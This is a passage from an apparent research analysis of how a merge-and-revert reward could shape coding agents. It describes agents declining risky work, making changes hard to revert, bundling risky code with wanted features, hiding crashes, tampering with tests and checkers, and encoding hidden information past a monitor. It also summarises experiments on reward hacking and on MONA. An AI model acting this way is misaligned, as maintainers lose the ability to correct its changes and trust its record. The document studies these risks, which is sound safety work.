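| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

Because R counts merges, it would favor the tasks at the top of this table even without a penalty. An agent working only on documentation would earn 0.82 per pull request on average, while one working only on performance would earn 0.55. The gap may reflect difficulty, but Pinna and colleagues note that maintainers may also review documentation less strictly.

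Studies give different impressions of how much easy work agents do. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* sorted 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects into 24 topics and found that documentation was the most common, with dependency updates and tests also frequent. In the data of Pinna and colleagues, features and bug fixes made up 57% to 75% of each agent's pull requests, and documentation at most 17%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found that features and fixes were the majority. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the 24 topics split feature work among headings such as user interface, cloud and logging, which makes documentation look large beside each of them.

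*Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) counted 1,478 documentation-related pull requests by agents and 519 by humans. Without the total number of pull requests from each group, these counts do not show that agents favor documentation.

Even a clear skew toward easy tasks would not be evidence that agents avoid risky work, because people usually decide which tasks agents get. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* explains the task mix this way, suggesting that developers delegate simple work where a serious defect is unlikely. Its results fit that explanation. Changes to software licences were among the rarest topics, yet maintainers merged them at one of the highest rates. An agent choosing tasks for their merge rate would presumably have done more of them, if more had been available.

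Changes over time do not suggest that agents are growing more cautious either. Pinna and colleagues found that between the early and late periods, the share of feature work rose by 9.8 percentage points for Devin, 8.1 for GitHub Copilot and 18.4 for Claude Code, though Claude Code had only 139 pull requests in total. The share fell by 5.7 points for OpenAI Codex. These shifts could also come from users learning to trust the agents with more.

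A larger problem is that these datasets contain only pull requests, so they would not show that an agent had declined a migration or talked the user into a smaller one. The experiment that varies the penalty across copies of one model could measure avoidance if the researchers also counted the tasks each copy declined, deferred or left unfinished.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

People have responded to a similar incentive. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass patients, first by hospital and then also by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied the effect of these "report cards" on elderly patients between 1987 and 1994 by comparing changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. It measured illness by each patient's hospital spending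 and days in hospital in the year before treatment.

By these measures, bypass patients in the two states became 3.74% to 5.30% less ill relative to those in other states. The researchers found no such decline among heart attack patients as a whole. Hospitals cannot easily choose whom to admit with a heart attack, so the difference suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier patients for bypass surgery. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on decisions.

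The published score improved while the sickest patients did worse. Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the healthier mix of patients, whereas earlier studies had taken it as a sign of better care. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. Doctors also performed fewer angioplasties on these patients, although the report cards did not cover that procedure.

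One benefit was that sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. Dranove and colleagues warn that they measured only the first few years and that long-run benefits could be large.

Adjusting for how ill patients were did not prevent patient selection, and the paper gives three possible reasons. Doctors know things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out. Weaker surgeons can hide this by treating healthy patients, who do nearly as well with any surgeon. And a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation, so a surgeon who dislikes risk avoids the cases where luck matters most.

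Two of these reasons also apply to a coding agent. An agent that has read the repository may know more about a task's difficulty than the designer who set the reward, and R does not adjust for difficulty. A weak agent that does only easy tasks would also be hard to distinguish from a strong one. A surgeon's fear for their reputation has no obvious counterpart in an agent, because training on the average reward does not add a dislike of risk. The case counts as behaviour observed under a similar reward, although the surgeon's record included every death, while R leaves out many defects.

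### Effort moves to what the reward measures

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give a general account of this problem. They argue that when a job has several parts, pay for performance also affects how workers divide their attention among those parts. Their main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents predicted that teachers would focus on basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

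In one of their results, a contractor remodeling a home divides attention between something measurable, such as finishing on time, and something that nobody can measure, such as care over details. The model assumes that the job is worthless without some care and that the contractor is willing to put in up to a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage.

- With a fixed wage, the contractor does not mind how to divide that amount of work, and so follows the homeowner's wishes.
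- With any bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on care earns less than an hour spent on speed. All the attention goes to speed, and the job becomes worthless.

In this model, the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk and the homeowner can measure the finishing time perfectly.

R measures whether an agent avoids reverts and traced bugs, but not whether it takes on work that matters. The result suggests that a strong penalty can be worse than none. It does not give the right value of c, and it does not carry over exactly, because an agent in training receives no wage and has no working hours to divide. The closest equivalent of the fixed wage is to leave the agent's existing willingness to do difficult work unchanged.

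Under the same theory, the case for rewarding the measured part of the work is stronger when effort on it makes the unmeasured part easier. An agent that learns to write thorough tests because of a defect penalty might also get better at migrations. For that to happen, the agent probably has to keep attempting difficult tasks long enough to improve, as the maths model did at a penalty of 2.93. Otherwise, the penalty may teach it to refuse them.

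### When caution is right

An agent that declines a migration with a 30% chance of failure may be doing the shop a favor. If a successful change is worth v to the user and a failed one costs h, the user wants the agent to try when

q < v/(v + h)

For the migration, v = 20. If a failure would cost the shop 20, the user's threshold is 0.5 and the agent should go ahead. If the shop would lose a week of payments, at a cost of 100, the threshold is 0.17 and the agent should decline or ask. Under R the agent declines in both cases, because neither v nor h affects its reward.

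*TIAR* (2026) shows that a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5, however difficult the questions are. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) adds that a model trained with one penalty learns one trade-off, so it generally has to be retrained when errors are more or less harmful than that penalty assumes. The harm can vary widely within a single project, since a bug in the checkout usually matters more than one on a page that only staff see.

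One remedy is an abstention cost, a charge of a whenever the agent declines or defers a task. Abstaining then earns −a, and the agent attempts a task when

q < (1 + a)/(1 + c)

| Abstention cost a | Threshold, c = 3 | Threshold, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Attempts everything | 0.40 |
| 9 | Attempts everything | Attempts everything |

The agent takes on the migration when a is above 0.2 for c = 3, or above 2 for c = 9.

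If the penalty for abstaining, a, is too large, the agent makes the opposite mistake, which Jackson and colleagues call over-eager editing. Suppose a maintainer asks the agent to "clean up old customers", which could mean archiving inactive accounts or deleting them, and the agent has a 0.6 chance of choosing wrongly. With a failure penalty of c = 3 and no penalty for abstaining, it asks. With a = 1.5, it acts whenever its chance of choosing wrongly is below 0.63, so it edits the customer records without asking. Once a reaches c, abstaining is penalized as much as failing, so the agent never gains by abstaining.

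No single value of a can correct the whole problem, because a moves the threshold for every task by the same amount. Suppose another task, renaming a database column, is worth 1 to the shop, would cost the shop 50 if it failed, and has q = 0.28. The shop wants the migration but not the rename. The rename has the lower q, so any a that makes the agent attempt the migration also makes it attempt the rename.

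Experiments with question-answering models suggest that the reward for abstaining, *a*, is also hard to tune. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, while *a* varied between runs. When *a* was −1, the models answered nearly everything. When it was −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly. At that setting, answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of a wrong answer is below 95%. Raising *a* further, up to 0, changed little, although the designers had hoped for a gradual adjustment.

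Rewarding action too highly has a similar effect in code. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained two models to judge whether short Python programs were correct. Calling a program correct earned a small, certain reward, and calling it buggy earned a larger one only if the model gave an input on which the program failed. When trying to show a bug in a faulty program earned, on average, about three times as much as calling it correct, the models found more of the real bugs. But one model recognised only 45% of the correct programs, down from 80% before this training, and the other recognised 52%, down from 74%. When the average reward was only twice as large, they recognised about as many correct programs as before.

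An abstention penalty works better when it applies only to tasks the model should have attempted. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, the models refused far more of them and their accuracy dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 restored more of the lost accuracy than 0.5, and the models still handled unanswerable questions well. The designers knew in advance which questions were answerable. For a coding agent, someone would have to decide which tasks it was right to decline, using information about value and harm that R does not contain.

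*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) avoids such labels by setting the reward for refusing each question according to how often an earlier version of the model answered it correctly. It then adjusts that reward during training if the model refuses too much or too little. For a coding agent, the obvious way to estimate success would be from its record of reverts and attributed defects on similar tasks, but that record has the same exposure bias as R. Edits to rarely used code would appear easy and edits to the checkout difficult, so the agent would receive less reward for declining to edit rarely used code than for declining to edit the checkout.

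## Making changes costly to roll back

Instead of declining a risky task, the shop's agent can accept it and make its change hard to undo. The maintainers may then trace a fault to that change and still leave the change in place, because reverting it would take more work than fixing the fault.

### The maintainers' choice

Suppose the shop allows one discount code per order and keeps it in a column of its orders table. The maintainers ask the agent to let customers combine codes. The agent adds a table that can hold several codes per order, but its code calculates the second discount from the original price instead of the reduced one, so customers pay too little. An accountant notices the error three weeks later.

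The maintainers have three options:

- Revert the change, at a cost of K. This covers the work of undoing it and the value of anything useful that disappears with it.
- Fix forward, at a cost of F. This includes the risk of a hurried repair, which *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* (2018) notes can exceed the risk of rolling back, because developers have little time to test.
- Leave the fault alone, at a cost of H, the harm it will do.

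Assume the maintainers pick the option that takes the fewest hours of work. If the agent kept the old column next to the new table, a revert takes 2 hours. If it deleted the column, the maintainers must first copy the codes back and decide what to do with orders that now have two codes, since the old column holds only one. That takes 6 hours.

| | Old column kept | Old column deleted |
|---|---|---|
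| Revert, K | 2 | 6 |
| Fix forward, F | 4 | 4 |
| Leave the fault, H | 10 | 10 |
| Cheapest option | Revert | Fix forward |
| Reward with c_r = 4 and no price on defects | −3 | 1 |

The fault is the same in both cases, but deleting the old data raises the reward by 4. If each such change has a 0.3 chance of a serious fault, deleting the old data every time raises the average reward from −0.2 to 1. Scoring each task once removes the gain from splitting but not this gain, because the maintainers revert nothing.

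Customers may even prefer the second outcome, since they keep the combined codes. But if the mistake costs the shop only a few pence per order, so that H is 3, the maintainers would revert the change at K = 2 and leave the fault in place at K = 6, where the agent would get the full reward for a faulty change.

Maintainers already fix forward most of the time. *ReDef* (2025) found about 430,000 reverts among 3.37 million fix-related commits in 22 projects, or roughly 13%. In *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of incident response, engineers rolled back to an earlier version in five incidents and deployed a fix in seven. So in many projects K may already be close to F or above it, and a small increase in K could change the decision.

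### What raises the cost of a revert

Stored data is the clearest reason a change can be hard to roll back. *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* says that a system can easily roll back a script's source code automatically, but that changes to a database's structure or contents may need manual work. The old code may also not run against the new database. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes a release as a bundle of programs, configuration files, database structures and passwords that a team has to version and deploy together.

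The shop could restore a backup of its orders from three weeks ago, but it would lose every order placed since then. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a change that writes to outside systems may need compensating transactions, such as refunds for wrong charges. Some effects, such as an email already sent, cannot be reversed.

Removing the old code path has a similar effect even when no data changes. If the agent deletes the old checkout code, the maintainers can no longer simply switch back to it. They have to restore code that nobody has run for weeks and adapt it to whatever has changed since.

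Those changes by themselves make a rollback harder. In *Change2Task*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to create training tasks for coding agents by removing old bug fixes from the current versions of projects, so that an agent would have to fix the bugs again. They accepted a reversal only if the tests for the bug passed before it, failed after it and passed again once the fix was restored, while other tests passed throughout. Simply applying the old patch in reverse worked for 81 of 621 bug fixes (13.0%).

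On a separate sample of 500 changes of five kinds, reversing the patch worked for 8.4%. Searching the file for the old code and replacing it where it now stood raised this to 25.0%, and letting a coding agent rewrite the reversal, with up to four attempts, raised it to 79.0%. Undoing a change would be easier for the shop, because its maintainers would be working with a change only three weeks old and would not need to pass such strict tests. The results also suggest that K is falling, because agents can now do much of the work of undoing a change.

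Reversals written by a language model can be faulty too. *Skill Issue* (2026) checked 280 tasks made with such reversals and rejected 56. In some, the model had removed an import that other code still needed, so the project no longer compiled. In others, it had removed the only call to a function but left the function behind. Thirty-six of the rejected tasks had already passed a check that ran the tests.

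The later a fault appears, the more work other people have built on the change. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) found that among Linux patches that developers reverted, the median delay before the revert was 20 days for one type of patch and 250 days for another. The agent can also build on its own change, as Devin often does within days of a merge. Each follow-up pull request earns a merge reward and can make the first one harder to remove.

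Reverting a change to a public interface, meaning the functions, file formats or web addresses that other people's programs use, can also cause problems outside the project. If the shop's delivery partners have rewritten their software to read several codes per order, a revert breaks it.

Automated reverts help mainly when a fault appears early. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) describes SafeRevert, a Google system that automatically reverts commits that make tests fail. At that point, little else depends on the commit. In the accountant's case, no test has failed, and the discovery comes three weeks later, when much may depend on the new table.

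### Bundling a wanted feature with a risky one

An agent can also raise K without touching any data, by including a feature people want in the same pull request. Suppose it kept the old column, so that undoing the discount code takes 2 hours, but the pull request also added gift cards, which customers now buy. If the maintainers revert everything, they need another 4 hours to restore gift cards. K is again 6, so they fix forward.

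Besides confusing SZZ, tangled changes could make an agent's work harder to roll back. *Failures and Fixes* calls rollback "a blunt tool" because it can undo more than the defect. In one incident, a change to the logging rate was easy to roll back because it was the only change in that deployment. The responders remarked that other commits would have made it harder.

Bundling gives the agent fewer merges than splitting, but it can still earn more reward. In the earlier example, the agent split a task into five pull requests, put all the risk into one and earned 3.8 on average. If it combined the risky piece with one of the wanted pieces and the maintainers then reverted nothing, it would open four pull requests and earn 4. It would lose the reward of 1 for the fifth merge but avoid an average penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. So the agent earns the most reward under R by splitting off the harmless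 work and attaching the risky work to a feature that people would miss.

### What a penalty for attributed defects recovers

When maintainers fix forward, the agent can still receive the penalty for an attributed defect, c_d. The next table keeps c_r at 4 and assumes that a revert does not also count as an attributed defect.

| Response to the fault | c_d = 0 | c_d = 0.5 | c_d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
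| Revert | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Fix forward, always traced | 1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Fix forward, traced 58% of the time | 1 | 0.71 | −1.32 |
| Leave the fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If reverts and attributed defects carry equal penalties and every fix is traced to the faulty change, the agent gains nothing by preventing a revert. But with SZZ's 58% success rate in the Linux kernel, the agent still gains 1.68 on average when the maintainers fix forward. The designer could raise c_d to about 6.9 to make the average penalties equal, but the success rate varies. It is zero for repairs that only add lines, so raising c_d has no effect on them.

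The penalty also fails if the maintainers write no fix, either because they leave the fault alone or because they deal with it outside the code. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers mitigated 15.2% of incidents by rolling back and 7.6% by adding or disabling features. If the shop turned off combined codes in a settings panel, the repository might contain neither a revert nor a fix.

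Reverting a change is often the fastest way to stop the harm, whereas a repair may wait until someone has time to write it. An agent that raises K can therefore also delay the maintainers' response until after the window ends.

### Influencing the decision that sets the reward

If a change is hard to revert, maintainers may keep it even when they know that it caused a fault. An agent that makes its changes hard to revert can therefore gain by influencing the maintainers' decision, which determines its reward. By contrast, code that fails quietly keeps people from learning about a fault, and code that confuses SZZ keeps them from tracing it.

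Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give two conditions under which an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event, meaning that causing it is a way to get reward. The agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must increase the reward it observes. Here the event is the maintainers' decision to keep the change. The agent can make this decision more likely in two ways:

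- It can write code with fewer faults, so that the maintainers have less reason to revert it.
- It can write code that is harder to undo, so that reverting it costs more.

R increases by the same amount either way. Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show which decisions and events affect which others. Influencing an event can be an instrumental goal only if a path leads from the agent's action through that event to the reward. Even when there is such a path, influencing the event may not be an instrumental goal.

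Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program that computes the reward initially favours rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the program, while other squares let the agent change the program's settings. An agent that maximizes reward changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds count, then pushes both into the goal area.

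An agent in the shop cannot edit the formula for R in this way. Raising K is closer to a different problem in their account, where the agent inappropriately influences the information the reward function receives about the world. One remedy they discuss is to base the reward on the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. For R, that would mean determining whether the maintainers would have reverted the change if undoing it had taken only 2 hours, which a repository does not record.

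*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) warns that an agent expecting reward from a course of action may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. It describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns 0. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot does better by staying indoors, although the designers wanted it to go out.

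Under R, an agent that declines a migration resembles the robot that stays indoors, and an agent that makes its migration irreversible resembles the robot that disables the button. Orseau and Armstrong prove that some learning methods can avoid the bias. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will choose the best action next, even if it was forced to take a different one. Under certain conditions, including limits on how often people interrupt the agent, it learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Sarsa, a related method that learns from the action the agent took, must be modified to do the same.

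Their solution does not work for R. They assume that the designers have specified the task correctly and that interruptions are not part of it, so the agent should learn nothing from being interrupted. But a revert is evidence that the work was bad, and the designer wants the agent to learn from it. An agent that ignored reverts would have no reason to raise K, but it would also have no reason to avoid the faults that lead to reverts.

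### When training can reinforce the behaviour

A policy can learn to make its changes hard to roll back only if it can affect the maintainers' decision about whether to revert them and the reward from that decision flows back to the action that influenced it.

Suppose the agent adds the new table in one pull request and deletes the old column in a second one two days later. If training scores each pull request only on its own outcome, the agent gets 1 for merging the second and nothing for protecting the first. If training adds up the rewards over both, deleting the column is worth 2.2 on average: 1 for the merge and 1.2 for the penalty it prevents. If the agent does everything in one pull request, training only has to credit the reward to the commands and edits of a single session, as it commonly does when a designer scores the session as a whole.

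The policy has little influence if other people control the costly steps. For example, the maintainers might write all database migrations themselves, or always revert a faulty change immediately and decide later what to rebuild.

### Experiments on multi-step reward hacking

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when reward does or does not flow back in this way. It defines multi-step reward hacking as a strategy that earns a high total reward through undesired behaviour and includes at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient. Adding a faulty table and then deleting the old column fits this definition when the policy learns the second step because it protects the first.

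Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each action only on

r(MONA) = r(immediate) + r(approval)

The second term is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a causal influence diagram of this set-up, the agent has no incentive to control later events or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by persuading the overseer that a bad plan is good.

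They compared the two methods in three environments:

| Environment | Result of ordinary training | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests, then code that must pass them | Trivial tests and code that passes only those | Broader tests and code that works better |
| A language model summarises a loan application, then decides on it using only the summary | Summaries that secretly convey the applicant's nationality | Neutral summaries and decisions that do not depend on nationality |
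| An agent in a grid pushes a box into a hole, watched by a camera | It blocks the camera and scores twice | It pushes in one box |

In the first two environments, both methods received exactly the same rewards, and only the distance over which reward flowed back differed.

The test-writing environment is the closest to R, because the agent's first action affects the check on its second. The agent was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and then for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to repeat one test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the test used a list that was already sorted, and the code returned its input unchanged. The agent earned a higher measured reward than with MONA, but its code did worse on tests it had not written. The researchers had prompted the agent to act as a bad programmer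 so that training could improve it, and they note that this may have affected what it learned.

In the loan environment, an accurate decision always agreed with the applicant's nationality but agreed with their finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinarily trained model rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It described otherwise identical applicants more favourably or more critically depending on their nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

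In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the third environment using data the team had released. The ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none. In his own short training runs, Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. In the best run, the agent showed no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. He attributes the low rate to too little training.

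A result from Farquhar and colleagues bears directly on R. They replaced the overseer's judgement of a loan summary with the outcome of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use the applicant's nationality. The hacking returned once approval depended on observed consequences, even though training did not credit the agent's actions with reward from its own later actions.

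A revert is also an observed consequence, so a designer who followed MONA strictly would leave reverts out and score each change on a reviewer's judgement at merge time. That removes the reward for raising K, but it also removes the evidence about faults reviewers missed, which made R attractive. And MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. If the agent adds the table and deletes the column in one pull request and the reviewer likes the tidy result, the agent still gets a high score. Farquhar and colleagues recommend closer monitoring instead of MONA for current systems.

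### Evidence from coding agents

The prediction that coding agents would make changes hard to roll back comes from how the reward is calculated. A few searches up to October 2026 found no documented case of an agent doing this to avoid a revert. The test-writing experiment shows that a language model can learn to weaken a later check on its own code, but that check was an automatic score, not a maintainer's decision about whether a revert was worth the effort.

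The nearest evidence from merged code is a study cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. It found that people removed agent code at about the same rate as human code (a hazard ratio of 1.11, not reliably different from 1) but made corrective changes to it more often (1.49). An agent that pushed maintainers to fix its changes rather than revert them would produce a pattern like this, but the simpler explanation is that agent code has more small bugs worth repairing.

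For the same reason, a low revert rate does not by itself show that the code is good. Kraishan found that maintainers reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as those written by humans. The revert rate depends on both how often the changes were faulty and how hard they were to undo, and he did not measure K.

### Good reasons for changes that are hard to undo

Many valuable changes have a high K because of what they do. A shop that must delete old customer records to comply with a privacy law should not be able to bring them back. Deleting an old column also prevents two copies of the same data from becoming inconsistent, and removing an old checkout means the maintainers no longer have to update it.

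Some changes also can't sensibly be split into small pieces that can be reverted separately. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes an agent asked to replace a central part of a large program, a migration affecting 160 files. The agent first declined to apply any changes, because a partial version would leave the code inconsistent and violate the specification, which required everything to change together. It then proposed ten steps, but the user asked for three, and the agent completed them. Reverting such a migration would take a lot of work, however carefully the agent had done it.

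The timing of a deletion may be a better clue than the deletion itself. A careful developer often keeps the old column until the new table has proved reliable, then deletes it. Under R, deleting the column protects the agent only while the observation window for the original change is open. In the experiment that varies the penalty across copies of one model, researchers could also record when each copy removes old data and code. If a higher penalty led to earlier deletions but no fewer faults, the agent would probably be deleting things to make rollback harder.

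## Whether training would produce these behaviours

The examples from the shop show which behaviours would raise R, but not whether an agent trained on R would acquire them. Reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour only under three conditions:

- The policy already behaves this way in some of its attempts.
- The behaviour earns more measured reward than what the policy would otherwise have done.
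- The difference in reward stands out from the noise and arrives while training can still use it.

Suppose a policy has two ways of doing a task. It takes one with probability p and earns d more reward on average that way. Training then pushes the policy toward that option with an average strength of

p × (1 − p) × d

If p is 0, training does not reinforce the behaviour, however large d is. The push at p = 0.1 is about nine times as strong as at p = 0.01, so a rare behaviour can spread slowly at first and then quickly.

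### What the policy already does

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's starting behaviour matters. The models received an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the puzzle or the checker. Training rewarded only passing the check, and the researchers separately recorded whether the arithmetic was right.

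Of eight models trained this way, two learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and, before repeating the reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. Several of them then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1-8B still did not learn to cheat. The researchers had kept only solutions that passed the check, which is a common way to clean training data, but the cheating solutions passed it too.

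In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research lab EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and trained Qwen 3 models on them. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that a weak checker had missed.

EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When not prompted to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. Models evidently differ in how readily they generalise to exploits they weren't trained on.

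Knowing about an exploit in advance helps a model learn to use it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave four open models descriptions of three ways to fool a test program, either in the prompt or in documents used for earlier training. All four then cheated during reinforcement learning. Prohibiting cheating in the prompt made it rarer and slower to emerge but did not prevent it.

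*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* also reports a result that points the opposite way from EleutherAI's. It tested agents that improve code step by step without any change to their weights. When the agents optimised graphics-processor code, 73.8% of attempts raised the visible score without improving performance on the real tasks. The share was 46.8% for a set of algorithm problems. Overall, it rose from 26.4% at 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% at 100.

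A higher rate of cheating at the start of training does not always mean that cheating becomes common sooner. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs of two small models on programming puzzles with loopholes, and recorded the first step at which the model cheated in half of its attempts. Some models that cheated more at the start reached that step later than models that cheated less. Models reached it sooner when they were given more attempts per puzzle, and ordering the puzzles from easy to hard made the cheating worse.

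All these experiments used tricks that a model seldom tries unprompted, such as rewriting a checker. Most behaviours that would raise R are ordinary engineering. Agents already catch exceptions too broadly, leave error handlers untested, open small pull requests and ask clarifying questions. EleutherAI's difficulty is therefore weaker evidence about R than it first appears, because an agent could raise R without discovering a new behaviour.

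### Which shortcuts pay

*The Verification Horizon* reports how often the Qwen team's agent took shortcuts on training tasks and how often those shortcuts succeeded, based on an automated review of its attempts. In these tasks, a set of tests decides whether the agent has resolved an issue. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it.

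| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieving a solution artefact, such as the original patch | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
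| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.25% | 41.47% |

The agent fitted code to the visible tests about seven times as often as it retrieved a solution, but its pass rate when it did so was below average. On these figures, training would reinforce retrieval and discourage tampering. Closing the known leaks seems to have removed the benefit of several shortcuts without stopping the agent from trying them.

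However, the figures pool different tasks, and an agent may tamper with tests mainly when it is stuck. Tampering could then have a low pass rate overall and still pass more often than honest attempts at the same hard tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that coding models searched for leaked answers mostly on harder tasks, which makes this explanation plausible.

The team then added a monitor to the training. It checks the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits, for patterns such as opening the original pull request, and lowers the reward when it finds one. A reviewing agent regularly inspects new attempts and adds any new tricks to the monitor's list of patterns.

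When a monitor was used in training, the share of solutions that passed the tests with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, averaged over three public benchmarks. The share of clean solutions, which passed without a flagged shortcut, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from 68.79% to 61.09%, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. The same monitor was also used to detect the shortcuts in these results, so any it missed are counted as clean solutions.

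This approach works because an agent almost never has a legitimate reason to open the original patch for the issue it is meant to solve. But the behaviours that raise R can be legitimate, so a list of forbidden patterns that included disabled options or small pull requests would also penalize good engineering.

### How much noise the signal can survive

R is noisy because most changes earn 1 and a few earn a large negative reward. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's training on live users is noisy even with fresh data and needs large batches to make progress.

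The next table gives the estimated number of attempts at similar tasks needed for each gap in reward to reach twice its typical chance error, assuming the policy makes the choice in 10% of attempts. The average rewards come from the earlier examples, with a penalty of 10 for the two rows about rare and busy paths and a revert penalty of 4 for the others.

| Choice | Average reward | Alternative | Attempts needed |
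|---|---|---|---|
| Split a task into five pull requests, with rewards added up | 3.80 | −0.20 | 10 |
| Deliver only the safest part of the payment migration | 0.80 | −0.20 | 45 |
| Edit a rare path instead of a busy one | 0.94 | 0.52 | 250 |
| Halve the chance of a defect on the busy path | 0.76 | 0.52 | 2,000 |
| Delete the old column, if that prevents one revert in five | 0.04 | −0.20 | 2,300 |

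Noise does not protect R from gaming. The one honest improvement in the table, writing busy-path code with half as many defects, takes about eight times as many attempts to detect as moving the edit to a rare path. A short training run could therefore produce an agent that has learned to move its edits to rare paths but has not yet learned to write better code.

In the payment example, too, the gap of almost 10 between swallowing the timeout and showing an error page would show after a few tries of each. The gap of only 0.18 between the caught exception and the proper live-path fix would take about 4,200 attempts to detect. Training on R would therefore quickly teach an agent to hide a crash, but slowly teach it to prefer hiding the crash to repairing the cause.

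Real tasks vary far more than these examples, so the true numbers would be higher, but a company whose agent makes thousands of changes a day could still collect that many.

### When only one attempt is merged

Many coding models train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts the same task several times, and training scores each attempt by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. As in the abstention trap, a group in which every attempt earns the same reward teaches nothing. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models (2026)* gives the chance of this for G attempts that each succeed with probability s:

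s^G + (1 − s)^G

If eight attempts at one task could all be merged and each had a 4.5% chance of a penalty (the rate of verified fixes in the 30-day study), about 69% of such groups would contain no penalised attempt and so provide no training signal. On the rare path, where the chance of a penalty is about 0.6%, 95% of groups would provide no signal.

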